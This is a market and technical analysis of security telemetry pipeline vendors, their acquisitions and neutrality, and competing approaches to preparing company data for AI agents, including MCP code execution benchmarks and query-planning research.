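SACR's method was fairly thorough for a market report. For the leading products, it checked vendors' questionnaire answers against demonstrations, screenshots and customers' accounts. It also talked to practitioners at banks, managed service providers and industrial companies. But people who have already bought a pipeline are likely to favor the idea, and customers who agree to be interviewed about a supplier are probably happier than average. SACR presents the worry about neutrality through themes and quotations rather than counts, so we can conclude that some buyers feel it strongly, but not how many.

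It is unclear whether vendors paid for the study. SACR calls its work "independent, practitioner-led". But in its earlier *Market Guide 2025*, which ranked many of the same companies, SACR disclosed that it could publish for free thanks to the "support and contribution of leading industry vendors", and that those vendors had accepted its independent analysis and criteria. "Support" may well mean money, though SACR did not say so, and the November report may have had a different arrangement. Taylor also held leadership roles in the pipeline business before joining SACR.

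This gives a buyer reason to trust some parts of the report more than others. The quotations about neutrality are believable, partly because they concern a risk that some of the vendors in the study would rather not discuss. The broader conclusion, that pipelines have become the "control plane" of security operations, is more favorable to the companies SACR ranks, and DataBahn quoted it when it launched its August products. SACR placed DataBahn in its second tier, the "pipeline leaders", and put only Cribl above it.

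### Cribl's growth

Cribl is the best evidence that a company can build a large business between other companies' products. Clint Sharp, Dritan Bitincka and Ledion Bitincka founded it in San Francisco in 2018. All three had worked at Splunk, where Sharp was a head of product, according to Contrary Research. They had seen how much Splunk's customers paid to store logs, and their first product sat in front of Splunk and reduced the amount of data sent to it.

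Cribl's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, passed $100 million in October 2023 and reached $200 million about fourteen months later. In February 2026 Cribl reported that it had passed $300 million during 2025, according to CRN's *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations*. The third $100 million therefore took about a year at most, so Cribl was adding revenue at least as fast in dollars as before, although its percentage growth slowed, as is normal for a company of this size.

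By mid-2025, Cribl's customers included more than 50 of the Fortune 100, and its net revenue retention was above 130%. DataBahn's is higher, at 180%, but Cribl publishes the revenue behind its figure. Investors had put $319 million into Cribl in August 2024, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. In *If You’re Not Using Data Pipeline Management For Security And IT*, the analyst firm Forrester called Cribl one of the earliest pipeline suppliers for security and the most ubiquitous, and named DataBahn among the alternatives.

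Neutrality seems to have helped Cribl grow by attracting partners as well as customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell newer SIEMs, both worked with Cribl on ways to bring in data from older ones. A pipeline that could send records anywhere was useful to companies trying to win Splunk's customers. These alliances may not last, because both companies have since moved to buy pipeline companies.

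Cribl's success is weaker evidence for the layer DataBahn is raising money to build. SACR reported in 2025 that Stream, Cribl's original pipeline, brought in the most revenue and was where most customers started. Cribl was also describing a future of AI agents by then, but Taylor and Aghaizu judged in November 2025 that the product had not caught up with that vision. Its AI features helped people write pipelines and queries, but AI analysts that issue thousands of queries on their own were still mostly an aspiration.

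Cribl, DataBahn's largest competitor, has since made a similar bet. The agent argument is now central to its sales pitch, and it has far more customers to sell to. When it announced the $300 million figure, Cribl said that agents work continuously and produce far more queries and logs than people do, enough to overwhelm older systems, according to Financial IT's *Cribl Surpasses $300 Million in ARR*.

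### When a neutral supplier sells security tools

In June 2025 SACR wrote that Cribl had no interest in moving into the SIEM market, which it considered crowded with strong competitors. Thirteen months later Cribl announced that it was buying CardinalOps, an Israeli company whose software identifies the kinds of attack a customer's detection rules would miss and repairs broken rules. Cribl did not disclose the price. Cribl (2026) called the deal "a flexible path toward replacing legacy SIEM architectures". In August Cribl bought technology from Radiant Security, a developer of AI software for investigating security alerts. Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised on both deals, called this Cribl's second security technology purchase of the year.

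DataBahn changed course even faster when it launched Lumen. According to SACR, in November 2025 Realm Security was planning to add detection to its pipeline, and Abstract Security already sold detection. A company that handles all of a customer's security records has an obvious opportunity to analyze them, so it's not surprising that so many pipeline suppliers are moving into analysis.

But this undermines the reason for trusting them to route the data. A company might keep Splunk for its alerts and use Cribl to decide which records Splunk receives. Once Cribl sells its own detection, it stands to gain if the customer sends less to Splunk and eventually drops it. Cribl's advice to send less might still be correct, but the customer has the same reason to doubt it as to doubt Splunk's advice to send more. Cribl could also favor itself less visibly, by taking longer to repair a connection to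 a competitor's product than to its own. The purchases are too recent to show whether any of this will happen.

Cribl replies that customers keep their freedom of choice. *What the CardinalOps acquisition means for you* (2026) still describes Cribl's platform as vendor-agnostic and says CardinalOps improves detection "across the tools they already run". Sharp, quoted in DBTA's *Cribl to Acquire CardinalOps Officially Entering the Security Market*, wrote that CardinalOps "isn't 'the SIEM'", only one of the capabilities needed to build something better. Michael Mumcuoglu, a founder of CardinalOps, told customers to expect an alternative to the SIEM in which they "pay for better protection, not more data volume".

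These replies establish that a customer *can* keep using Splunk, but the original argument was about who profits from the customer's choice. Sharp also called CardinalOps the foundation for "a complete, open alternative to the SIEM stack", so it is hard to see Cribl as indifferent to whether its customers keep their current SIEM.

DataBahn calls itself "independent by design" because it supports any source, destination and model and lets customers own their keys. These are useful protections. Lumen is also a smaller step so far than Cribl's purchases, since it investigates threats when an analyst asks. But DataBahn's partnership with Microsoft gives it a reason to stay on good terms with one SIEM supplier.

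A better defense of both companies is that they would lose a lot by abusing their position. Cribl built its $300 million of recurring revenue largely on customers who send data to other companies' products, and those customers would notice if the connections got worse. DataBahn is smaller and has even less room to annoy the owners of the systems it connects to. But a security vendor that buys a pipeline has similar reasons for restraint. SentinelOne, for example, pledged in *Observo AI and the Future of the Autonomous SOC* to keep offering its newly bought pipeline to enterprises that use none of its other products. The share of income that depends on keeping such a promise is probably larger for Cribl and DataBahn at present, but it will shrink if their security products succeed.

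A customer can reduce the risk without guessing at a supplier's motives. It can keep a full copy of its raw records in an open format, in storage it controls, and compare what the pipeline removed with what its detection rules needed. It can also ask for a price that doesn't depend on where the data is sent.

### Other companies selling help for agents

Neutrality also does little to distinguish DataBahn from companies outside security that offer agents similar help under similar labels. Redpanda, which makes software for streaming data between applications, sells an "Agentic Data Plane" that connects agents to company data and controls what they do with it. Orchestra schedules and monitors the jobs that move and transform business data. Euno and Jedify work on the context layer, a shared, machine-readable description of what a company's data means. Agents consult this description before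 they query the data.

An example from outside security makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent for last quarter's revenue in Canada. Redpanda's software could carry new orders to the agent as customers place them. Orchestra's could show whether the overnight job that adds up the orders had finished. Euno tracks how a company's tables, metrics and dashboards depend on one another, which would help the agent find the finance department's definition of revenue. Jedify builds a model of the business from its databases and other tools, so the agent can match the manager's words to the right tables.

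DataBahn starts from machine logs, where the hard problems are volume, changing formats and working out which device an address belonged to. Its experience there does not obviously carry over to deciding what counts as revenue. A company that wanted agents to answer questions about both logs and revenue might need two of these products, and would then have to choose, pay for and connect more than one "neutral" layer.

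## The case for building the layer into existing platforms

Large companies usually already pay for a SIEM, a monitoring service and a business data platform, and vendors of all three now offer to prepare data for AI agents. Security and monitoring vendors want to do this work alongside detecting attacks and failures in telemetry. Data platform companies want to do it where customers keep their sales and finance records and agreed definitions of terms such as "revenue". A company that accepts either offer has much less reason to buy a separate product from DataBahn.

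### Four purchases in eight months

Between August 2025 and April 2026, four listed companies each bought a telemetry pipeline vendor. Three of them, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, mainly sell security software. The fourth, Dynatrace, sells observability software, which uses logs, metrics and traces to show how well applications are running.

| Buyer | Pipeline company | Announced | Completed | Price |
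|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Onum | 27 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | $253.8 million |
| SentinelOne | Observo AI | 8 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | $185.3 million |
| Palo Alto Networks | Chronosphere | 19 November 2025 | 29 January 2026 | $3.35 billion |
| Dynatrace | Bindplane | 8 April 2026 | 14 April 2026 | $100.2 million |

The prices for Onum and Bindplane come from the financial filings of CrowdStrike and Dynatrace. The price for Observo AI comes from SentinelOne's quarterly report, which Boardroom Alpha (2025) reproduces. Palo Alto Networks announced the Chronosphere price. Bloomberg Government's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire Chronosphere for $3.35 Billion* (2025) gives the date of that announcement, and BriefGlance's *Palo Alto Networks Acquires Chronosphere to Bolster AI Observability and Security* gives the completion date.

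Some published prices are higher than the ones the buyers recorded. *Story Stocks*, a market commentary, put Onum at $290 million. CrowdStrike's figure leaves out $15.2 million of cash that Onum already held and share awards that Onum's staff will earn by staying, which may explain the difference. SentinelOne at first expected to pay about $225 million for Observo AI, according to a filing that FinancialReports reproduces. When SentinelOne bought PingSafe earlier, it treated some of the shares it issued as future pay rather than as part of the price, and it probably did the same with Observo AI.

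Chronosphere sells a full observability platform, and the pipeline is only one part of it. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $160 million by September 2025, and Palo Alto Networks paid roughly 21 times that revenue for the fast-growing business. The other three companies together cost about $539 million, less than a sixth as much, and their prices are a better guide to what a pipeline is worth.

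The accounts also give a rough idea of what the buyers wanted. A buyer has to divide the price among the assets it can identify, such as software and customer relationships, and records the remainder as goodwill. CrowdStrike initially valued Onum's technology at $20.6 million and its customer relationships at $0.8 million, and recorded 91% of the price as goodwill. SentinelOne valued Observo AI's customer relationships at $3.5 million and recorded 82% of the price as goodwill.

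High goodwill is normal when a large company buys a start-up. CrowdStrike recorded 89% of the price as goodwill for Adaptive Shield, a security company it bought in 2024 for somewhat less than Onum. But it valued Adaptive Shield's customer relationships at $7.5 million, more than nine times the figure for Onum. CrowdStrike clearly didn't buy Onum for its existing sales. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Onum's staff, growth in new markets, and the benefits of combining Onum with its own products.

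### What the buyers said they gained

CrowdStrike is best known for software that protects laptops and servers, but it also sells a SIEM and wants customers to move to it from older ones. In its post on the deal, CrowdStrike said Onum would make it easier to bring in data from other products and to switch SIEMs. It also promised up to 50% lower storage costs and up to 70% faster response to incidents, but didn't explain how it measured either.

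In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) mentioned another benefit, detecting threats inside the pipeline. Suppose an account fails to log in fifty times in a minute. A SIEM normally stores those records before a rule searches them, but a pipeline that ran the rule could raise the alert as the records passed through. This is probably the best technical reason to combine a pipeline with detection. An independent supplier would have to start selling detection to offer the same thing.

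SentinelOne (2025) made a similar case for Observo AI, saying the pipeline would feed SentinelOne's own SIEM and cut data volumes by up to 80%, while letting customers recover the full logs when needed. Palo Alto Networks said Chronosphere's pipeline would make very large amounts of data affordable to take in. According to Forrester's *Paying To Observe It All*, that data would feed XSIAM, Palo Alto's platform for security teams. Forrester added that security vendors cannot protect AI agents without seeing what the agents do, which gives vendors a reason to own monitoring software too.

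Dynatrace had a more specific need. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Extends Observability Platform with Bindplane Acquisition* identified a gap in its data collection, which Bindplane fills by managing up to a million small collection programs from one place. In its announcement, Dynatrace (2026) also described Bindplane as a way to move customers from older monitoring tools to newer ones, so its pipeline, like CrowdStrike's, brings in customers as well as data.

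All four buyers said that customers could keep using the pipelines with some independence from the rest of their products:

- CrowdStrike said Onum connects any source to any destination. Its post did not commit to selling Onum as a separate product.
- SentinelOne promised routing to its own SIEM "or any other destination", and support for open formats such as OCSF.
- Palo Alto Networks is keeping Chronosphere's pipeline on sale as a stand-alone product, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Completes $3.3B Acquisition Of Chronosphere For AI Observability Push*.
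- Dynatrace is also keeping Bindplane as a stand-alone product, and Bindplane's chief executive, Kelly, in *Dynatrace to Acquire Bindplane*, committed the company to routing data to multiple destinations.

Dynatrace's product page still lists "other destinations" for Bindplane, so that promise has held at least in a basic sense. It is harder to tell whether a company that buys a pipeline will maintain connections to rivals' products as carefully as connections to its own. Customers could check by comparing how long the company takes to repair each connection after a product changes its format.

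### Splunk's argument and the Cisco Data Fabric

Splunk is in an unusual position in this debate because Cribl and others built their pipelines partly to reduce customers' Splunk bills. In *The Great Telemetry Debate*, a post on Splunk's site, Pimpalkhare criticizes both the recent buyers and the independent suppliers. Pimpalkhare argues that a pipeline attached to a monitoring product will prepare data for monitoring and one attached to a SIEM will prepare it for security, so neither will give all of a company's teams a shared picture of what is happening.

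Pimpalkhare argues against independent pipelines because customers pay twice, once to process and move the data and again to store and analyze it. This is true, but people buy pipelines to reduce the second bill. If a filter saves a company $500,000 a year on its SIEM and costs $200,000, the company spends less overall even though it pays twice.

Pimpalkhare's point about fixed formats is stronger. Many pipelines rewrite each record before storing it, so schema drift can damage the record or stop it from arriving, and nobody can recover a field the pipeline has discarded. The alternative, called schema-on-read, is to store the raw record and work out its structure when someone searches for it. A bad parser can still give a wrong answer, but the company can correct the parser and search again.

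Cisco has built its Data Fabric around this idea. Norris describes its main parts in *Cisco Data Fabric*, and the September logon to the payroll server shows how they fit together. Splunk's Edge Processor, running close to the server, could hide sensitive fields, remove unneeded ones and send the record on. The Machine Data Lake would store the raw record in an open format. If analysts searched payroll logons often, the company could promote those records to a faster and more expensive index.

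When the engineer asked about 198.51.100.23 in November, Splunk's Federated Search would check Splunk's own indexes, the Machine Data Lake, and outside stores such as Amazon S3, Azure Blob and Snowflake. A Context Layer would list the available sources and use a knowledge graph to connect the address to machines, services and users. The September record would still be in the Machine Data Lake if the company had sent it there.

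Norris also describes how an agent would investigate a problem before anyone asks about it. One model detects unusual network traffic, and a second, trained on measurements over time, checks whether the change is seasonal, such as a rise in traffic to a payroll server at the end of every month. If it is not, a third model compares the change with recent security events. The agent then finds the affected machines and users in the knowledge graph, searches the stores for evidence, and either proposes a resolution or passes the case to an analyst.

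Most of this will sound familiar, because Cisco and DataBahn offer very similar sets of parts:

| Job | DataBahn | Cisco and Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Collect, filter and route records | Smart Edge and Highway | Edge Processor and Ingest Processor |
| Repair parsers when formats change | Cruz | AI-Powered Data Management |
| Search several stores at once | Federated Search | Federated Search |
| Connect addresses, machines and users | Reef | Context Layer |
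| Connect a customer's own agents | MCP Hub | Splunk MCP server |
| Keep raw records | A store the customer chooses | Machine Data Lake |

DataBahn therefore can't distinguish itself from Cisco with a list of features. A buyer would have to compare how well each part works, how much freedom it leaves the customer, and whether it is finished. Norris writes that Cisco has delivered all the major capabilities of the Data Fabric, but Pimpalkhare describes the Machine Data Lake as in alpha, an early stage of testing. Much of the design depends on the lake because it holds the complete history that agents are supposed to search. A company should confirm that the lake is ready for everyday use before giving up another product.

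Pimpalkhare warns that a company that lets one tool own all its data may end up with a "platform silo". Federated Search reduces that risk for Splunk's customers because they can leave data in Snowflake or Amazon's storage. They would still depend on Splunk for the searches, the knowledge graph and any agents they had built with its tools. Moving the data would be fairly easy, but rebuilding what helps an agent find and understand it would take much longer.

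### Why logs cannot define an active customer

Databricks approaches the problem from business data. It sells a "lakehouse", which stores data cheaply in open formats, like a data lake, but lets companies organize and query it like a database. *Databricks Data + AI Summit* (2026), a brief by the consulting firm Bain & Company on Databricks' June conference, describes how three Databricks products fit together.

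Unity Catalog tracks a company's data, including where each table came from, who may use it, and how the company calculates its metrics. Genie Ontology, Databricks' context layer, records how the business defines its terms and connects those definitions to tables, documents, applications and people. Lakewatch is a SIEM that runs on the same lakehouse, so its agents can investigate an attack using both security and business records.

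Suppose the attacker at 198.51.100.23 also got into the company's customer website. The logs show successful logons to six accounts, and the chief executive asks how many active customers the attack affected. The company's sales records contain the following information about those accounts:

| Account | Organization | Most recent order |
|---|---|---|
| alder-1 | Alder Foods | 12 days ago |
| alder-2 | Alder Foods | 12 days ago |
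| birch-1 | Birch Travel | 140 days ago |
| cedar-1 | Cedar Clinic | 61 days ago |
| dune-1 | Dune Films | 20 days ago, since refunded in full |
| qa-test | The company itself | None |

The logs contain only the first column. A context layer could supply the rest of what the agent needs with an entry like this one, which is invented and does not follow Databricks' own format:

```
ILLUSTRATION: a definition in a context layer

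term          active customer
count         organizations, not accounts
include       at least one paid order in the past 90 days
exclude       orders refunded in full
              the company's own test accounts
find it in    sales.orders, sales.refunds, crm.accounts
approved by   finance department
```

An agent with only the logs would probably answer six. Removing the test account gives five, and counting Alder Foods once gives four. Birch Travel has not ordered in the past 90 days, which leaves three. Dune Films got a refund, so the correct answer is two. Each wrong answer follows from a reasonable reading of "active customer", and even a very capable agent could not tell which answer is right without knowing what the company means by the term.

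DataBahn's pipeline could attach an organization's name to each logon, but it would have to get the name, and the rules for what counts as active, from the sales and finance systems. The information could also go out of date. If the pipeline marked Dune Films as active at the time of the logon and the refund came a week later, the label would now be wrong. An investigator tracing a device usually needs to know who had an address at the time, but the chief executive is asking about customers who are active today.

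This is a good argument for keeping business definitions close to business data. Bain makes the related argument that agents working from copies may act on old or inconsistent versions of the same table. A copy of the orders table that updates each night would still count Dune Films for several hours after its refund. Bain also points out that once a company defines a metric in a shared layer, all its agents can use that definition, even if the company changes the AI model behind them.

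The logs don't necessarily need to move to Databricks as well. An agent could get the six account names from DataBahn and then look up in Databricks which ones belong to active customers. This works well for six accounts, but with 600,000 the company would not want a language model to read the whole list, so ordinary software would have to match it against the sales records. Databricks has an advantage in that matching if it already holds both the logs and the sales records. Otherwise, the company has to decide whether it needs such matching often enough to justify storing its logs in the lakehouse.

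Databricks also has less experience than DataBahn in connecting to security products and parsing their data. In June it was planning to buy Panther, a security company whose software would bring more than 100 security integrations to Lakewatch. DataBahn advertises more than 600 ready-made connections, though the two companies may count them differently. A company that moved to Lakewatch too early could lack a parser for an important firewall, even if it had excellent definitions of its customers.

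A context layer cannot settle disagreements about definitions either. Finance may count customers over 90 days to track revenue, while marketing uses 30 days to see who is responding to a campaign. The software can store both definitions, but somebody has to tell the agent which one the chief executive meant. Bain's brief is favorable to Databricks and cites no measurements of how much time companies spend on this work or how much their agents improve afterwards.

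Snowflake, Databricks' main rival, has moved into monitoring by buying the observability company Observe, whereas Databricks has built a SIEM. A more important difference is that Google's Knowledge Catalog gathers definitions from other companies' products, as *What's new in the Agentic Data Cloud* (Gutmans and Ahmad, 2026) describes. In April 2026 Google was also offering early versions of features that read directly from Databricks' and Snowflake's catalogs. If these work well, a company could keep its data in Databricks and still use it with Google's agents, which would weaken the case for putting everything on one platform.

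Google's catalog also infers what data means from how employees use it. This could save a lot of work, but common practice is not always correct. If most employees estimate active customers by counting accounts because it is quicker, the catalog may adopt that definition instead of the finance department's. Someone should still approve the most important definitions.

### What bundling saves

When a platform includes a pipeline, the customer has one less contract to negotiate and one less supplier to check for security. Some of the installation may already be done. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, run its software on their laptops and servers. These savings matter most to a mid-sized company with one SIEM and a small security team, which is the kind of customer DataBahn plans to pursue with its new funding.

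Whether a built-in pipeline saves money depends on what happens at renewal. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for its SIEM and $200,000 for an independent pipeline, and the SIEM vendor offers its own pipeline for free. Accepting saves the company $200,000 a year, but the independent pipeline also made the SIEM easier to replace. If the vendor later raises the SIEM's price by 20%, the saving disappears, and at 30% the company pays $100,000 a year more than before.

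The company could resist the increase if the bundled pipeline sent records to a rival SIEM equally well. The buyers' promises about other destinations are therefore worth money to their customers, and it would be sensible to put them in the contract. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Dynatrace did not publish prices for a bundled pipeline when they announced their deals, so the size of the savings is unclear.

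Another problem is that large companies may use several of these platforms. One company could have CrowdStrike on its laptops, Dynatrace watching its applications, Splunk as its SIEM and Databricks for its business data. Each supplier now offers some way to collect, prepare or explain data for agents. If the company turned them all on, it could end up with several versions of the payroll logon and two knowledge graphs that disagree about who owns the server. It would have to put one supplier in charge of data from that supplier's competitors.

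Some suppliers seem to recognize that they can't cover everything. Dynatrace has announced a partnership with CrowdStrike that combines CrowdStrike's security data with Dynatrace's data about running applications. Both companies had bought pipelines, but each still lacked data that the other had. Customers who use both products may be happy with this arrangement, although it falls short of a single platform.

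### Whether the layer can stand alone

The purchases are good evidence that pipelines matter to security and monitoring vendors. Four companies with large engineering teams chose to buy one rather than build it or rely on a partner. Others are building their own. Sumo Logic, which sells both a SIEM and monitoring software, extended its platform further into managing data pipelines in September 2026 (Sumo Logic, 2026). Customers may soon expect a SIEM to include a basic pipeline, in which case DataBahn will have to show that its version is worth paying for separately.

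The deals are weaker evidence that a pipeline company cannot survive alone. Onum and Observo AI sold themselves when their customer relationships were worth very little, before testing whether they could build a large independent business. Cribl has stayed independent and passed $300 million in recurring revenue. Pipelines also still seem to have a market as separate products, since the research firm Gartner published a 2026 ranking of observability pipelines. Dynatrace's Bindplane was among the leaders, which suggests that a pipeline can remain a recognized product after a larger company buys it.

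Remaining only a pipeline company looks much harder. Cribl and DataBahn have both moved into security analysis, while detection vendors have bought pipelines. An independent company can sell a product that both prepares and analyzes data, as Cribl is trying to do, but then it looks a lot like the platforms it used to sit between.

The four deals offer little evidence about the layer for AI agents that DataBahn is raising money to build. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne both mentioned agents when they announced their purchases, but they bought software for filtering, enriching and routing telemetry. The deal prices show demand for the kind of product DataBahn started with. The closest matches to its newer plans are the context layers at Cisco, Databricks and Google, which those companies are selling as parts of much larger platforms.

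Purchases of pipeline companies may have slowed since the spring. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals in October 2026. It named six companies, including Anthropic and Proofpoint, that announced significant deals, and none of the six is known for SIEMs or monitoring software. The remaining deals could still include a smaller pipeline purchase.

DataBahn could still be acquired. CrowdStrike paid more than four times as much for Onum as DataBahn has raised from investors, and SentinelOne paid about three times as much for Observo AI. Customers who chose DataBahn for its independence would lose their main reason for using it, and they might have little time to react. The Onum deal closed sixteen days after it was announced, the Observo AI deal after fourteen and the Bindplane deal after only six. These customers should ask for the right to end their contracts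 without penalty if another vendor buys DataBahn.

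## The case for letting agents query sources directly

Independent suppliers and large platforms disagree about who should prepare data for AI agents, but both assume somebody should do it in advance. Some engineers and researchers think companies need much less preparation than either group is selling. They argue that a capable model can find the right data store, read its format, write its own query and discard what it doesn't need. As models get better at these steps, a company needs less permanent software between its agents and its data.

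*From silos to insights*, an article by engineers at Amazon Web Services, proposes to "let AI agents talk directly to the systems where data lives". But it recommends a catalog of tables for data in bulk storage, and suggests fully direct access mainly for operational databases with stable formats, such as a customer support system.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, makes a narrower case for using fewer specialized tools. Its *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* argues that engineers who build elaborate tools are guessing what the model needs. Vercel replaced the 18 tools in its own data agent, d0, with a single tool that runs shell commands. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), d0's success rate rose from 80% to 100% and it used 37% fewer tokens. Those success rates could have come from a test of only five questions, so they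 are weak evidence of how often d0 now fails.

Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, favor letting the model choose its own steps. Rigid instructions often sent OpenAI's agent down the wrong path, and it did better with general guidance. Willison (2025), a software engineer, writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he prefers ordinary command-line programs to MCP for coding agents.

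### How an agent works without a pipeline

Suppose the company in the earlier example had not bought DataBahn, and the engineer asked an agent which machines 198.51.100.23 had contacted. Each store has an MCP server, a program that offers the store's functions to agents as tools. The agent first requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes, such as a search term and a range of dates.

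Next the agent inspects the structure of the data. In AWS's example, a user asks how many streaming events took place in February 2026. The agent fetches the table's column names, data types and partition keys. The partition keys group the stored files by year, month, day and hour, so the agent can write a query that opens only February's files. The raw firewall archive has no named columns, so the agent would have to infer them from a few lines.

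With ordinary MCP, every record that matches the query comes back for the model to read. With code execution, also called code mode, the agent writes a short program that calls the tools, and the model reads only what the program prints. For the firewall archive, the program might look like this:

```
ILLUSTRATION: a program the agent might write

machines = set()
for line in archive.search("198.51.100.23", since="2026-09-01"):
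    fields = line.split(",")
    if fields[7] == "198.51.100.23":   # who opened the connection
        machines.add(fields[8])        # the machine contacted
print(machines)
```

If the search finds 10,000 lines of 50 tokens each, reading them all would take 500,000 tokens. The program takes fewer than 200 tokens to write and prints three addresses. But it is also a parser that nobody has reviewed, and schema drift could break it as silently as it could break a parser in a pipeline.

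### How many tokens this saves

Anthropic, the AI company that launched MCP in 2024, gave an example in *Code execution with MCP* in November 2025. An agent has to download the transcript of a sales meeting and attach it to a customer's record. With ordinary MCP, the model loads the definitions of all its tools, reads the transcript, and then writes it all out again for the next tool. A two-hour meeting could add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic calculates that loading only the definitions the agent needs cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. A program can also pass the transcript between the tools without the model reading it.

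This is an illustration rather than a test, and Anthropic's later figures are more modest. *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) reports that loading definitions on demand cut the tokens used for them by more than 85%, and that processing results in code cut token use by about 37% on complex tasks. Anthropic's advice on using fewer tokens is a little more credible because the company sells them.

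Carey reports a larger saving at the internet company Cloudflare in *Code Mode*. Defining a separate tool for each of Cloudflare's 2,500 operations would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare instead offers one tool that searches the operations and another that runs code, which together take about 1,000 tokens. The 99.9% saving is measured against an unusable option, because the 2,500 definitions would not have fitted into the leading models' working memory.

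In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) ran a more careful test and published the plan in advance. Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. For code execution, Rai gave the models hints about what each tool returns, such as field names, then repeated the test without the hints.

| Model | Tokens per task, ordinary MCP | Tokens per task, code | Success, ordinary MCP | Success, code | Success, code without hints |
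|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 4,362 | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 | 5,112 | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 7,553 | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Code execution cut token use by 70 to 90%. It also clearly raised the success rates of Qwen and Nemotron, though Gemma's small gain could be chance. The hints made a big difference for the two weaker models and almost none for Qwen, which fits the claim that better models need less help. Rai also tested a small model that chose tools for the agent in advance, but could not confirm that adding it worked better than code execution alone. However, results from three fairly small models cannot establish a trend, and Rai had checked that every task was solvable, which is not guaranteed in a real investigation.

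*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi et al., 2026) compared code execution with ordinary MCP on ten servers. Code execution used fewer tokens and gave results of similar quality on most tasks, but it did worse on some tasks that involved three servers, typically because the program left out a condition. Ordinary MCP has an advantage when each step depends on what the last one found, as it often does when tracing an attacker. Running programs written by a model also gives attackers more ways to break in.

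Less evidence supports Willison's preference for command-line programs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared them with MCP inside five coding agents. MCP used 43% fewer tokens in Claude Code but 16 times as many in Codex, and each side had only two to four completed runs, too few to establish which uses fewer tokens.

### The cost of exploring

An agent that starts out knowing nothing about a company's data has to spend time learning about it. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, recorded 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model to answer questions that each required two databases. The agent ran an average of 12.7 queries per attempt, seven of which only explored tables and columns. If employees asked 1,000 such questions a day, agents would run 7,000 queries just to learn what the company's databases contain.

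Hints from a human expert, such as which column held the relevant information, reduced the total by 18%. That saving is useful but would not pay for much software on its own. OpenAI's experience suggests a larger benefit. Xu and colleagues show their agent still working on a question about daily users after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. When it could use a memory of earlier corrections to find the right tables, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds. However, this is one question, chosen by the agent's developers, at a company with 70,000 datasets.

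Agents can save what they learn, and OpenAI's does, but the company also runs a daily pipeline that combines table descriptions, past queries and explanations drawn from its own code. Vercel's d0 likewise reads a maintained description of what the company's data means. Both agents search freely, but they rely on descriptions prepared in advance. Both companies therefore still maintain permanent software, though it now explains records rather than moving them.

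Such software may not take much work to build. VentureBeat reported that two engineers built OpenAI's agent in three months, with AI writing more than 70% of the code. A company with good engineers might reasonably do the same instead of buying a product. But ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, based on an interview with the head of data platform engineering, attributes the agent's simple design to the strong data infrastructure beneath it. A company with twelve SIEMs and an archive of unparsed firewall logs would have more work to do on its data first.

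### Free search or a written plan

Wenz, Treutwein and colleagues (2026) agree in *RUBICON* that data should stay where it is, but they don't trust a model to decide how to search it. Models can turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, with more than 80% accuracy on public tests. On BEAVER, a test inspired by real company databases, accuracy is about 10%, rising to just over 30% when the prompt names the right tables and the links between them. Models have not seen company databases in training, and these databases often have obscure column names and several tables that look alike.

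RUBICON therefore uses an explicit plan. This invented example asks which of the servers that the attacker logged on to hold personal data:

```
ILLUSTRATION: a plan in RUBICON's query language

FIND  machine, time
FROM  lake.logons
WHERE src_endpoint.ip = '198.51.100.23'
JOIN
FIND  machine, owner
FROM  inventory.servers
WHERE servers that hold personal data
```

The plan specifies the exact stores and columns and leaves only the last condition in ordinary language. Each store has an adapter, called a wrapper, that translates its half of the plan into a query the store can run and returns a table. RUBICON then joins the two tables on their shared `machine` column. The engineer can inspect each table before the join, and could notice that FILE-SRV-02 was missing from the first.

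The researchers tested RUBICON on seven questions about a university, each of which required two of five sources. Every system used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. RUBICON answered all seven correctly, using an average of 242 tokens per question with a full plan and 2,440 with a natural-language request. Agents that planned their own searches got none right and used up to 34,772 tokens. They chose the right sources for at most one of the seven questions.

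With a written plan, a team of agents went to the right sources every time but answered only two of the seven questions correctly. The paper attributes the wrong answers to how the agents combined their results. Each agent reported in prose, so the model had to match names across paragraphs instead of joining two tables.

This is a good argument for keeping results in tables, but an agent that writes code can do that too, and the researchers did not test one. They also used only seven questions, which they wrote for their own system. An agent can also produce a plan that people can inspect. OpenAI's agent chooses its own steps, then lists its assumptions and links to the results of each query. An engineer investigating an attack could require the same, and save the agent's queries with the answer so a colleague could rerun them.

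### Permissions, missing records and busy systems

An agent that queries sources directly also has to follow each store's own permissions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, tested two agents on 21 invented questions from users in four roles. The agent that turned each question straight into a query broke the access rules seven times, while the one that checked permissions first never broke them. The two were equally accurate on the questions they both answered. But the first agent had no permission check, so the test shows the danger of omitting one rather than a flaw in direct access.

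OpenAI's agent can query only the tables its user already has permission to open. This limit is simplest to enforce when one system stores every employee's permissions. If the SIEM, the data lake and the firewall archive each have their own list, somebody has to keep the lists consistent. AWS lists identity and authorization among the open questions.

A harder problem is that an agent cannot find a record that nobody kept. In the November investigation, the agent found the September logon only because a pipeline had put a copy in the data lake. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case at OpenAI, where an employee asked an agent why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dipped in December. The agent traced the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November 2025, but it could not recover the missing records.

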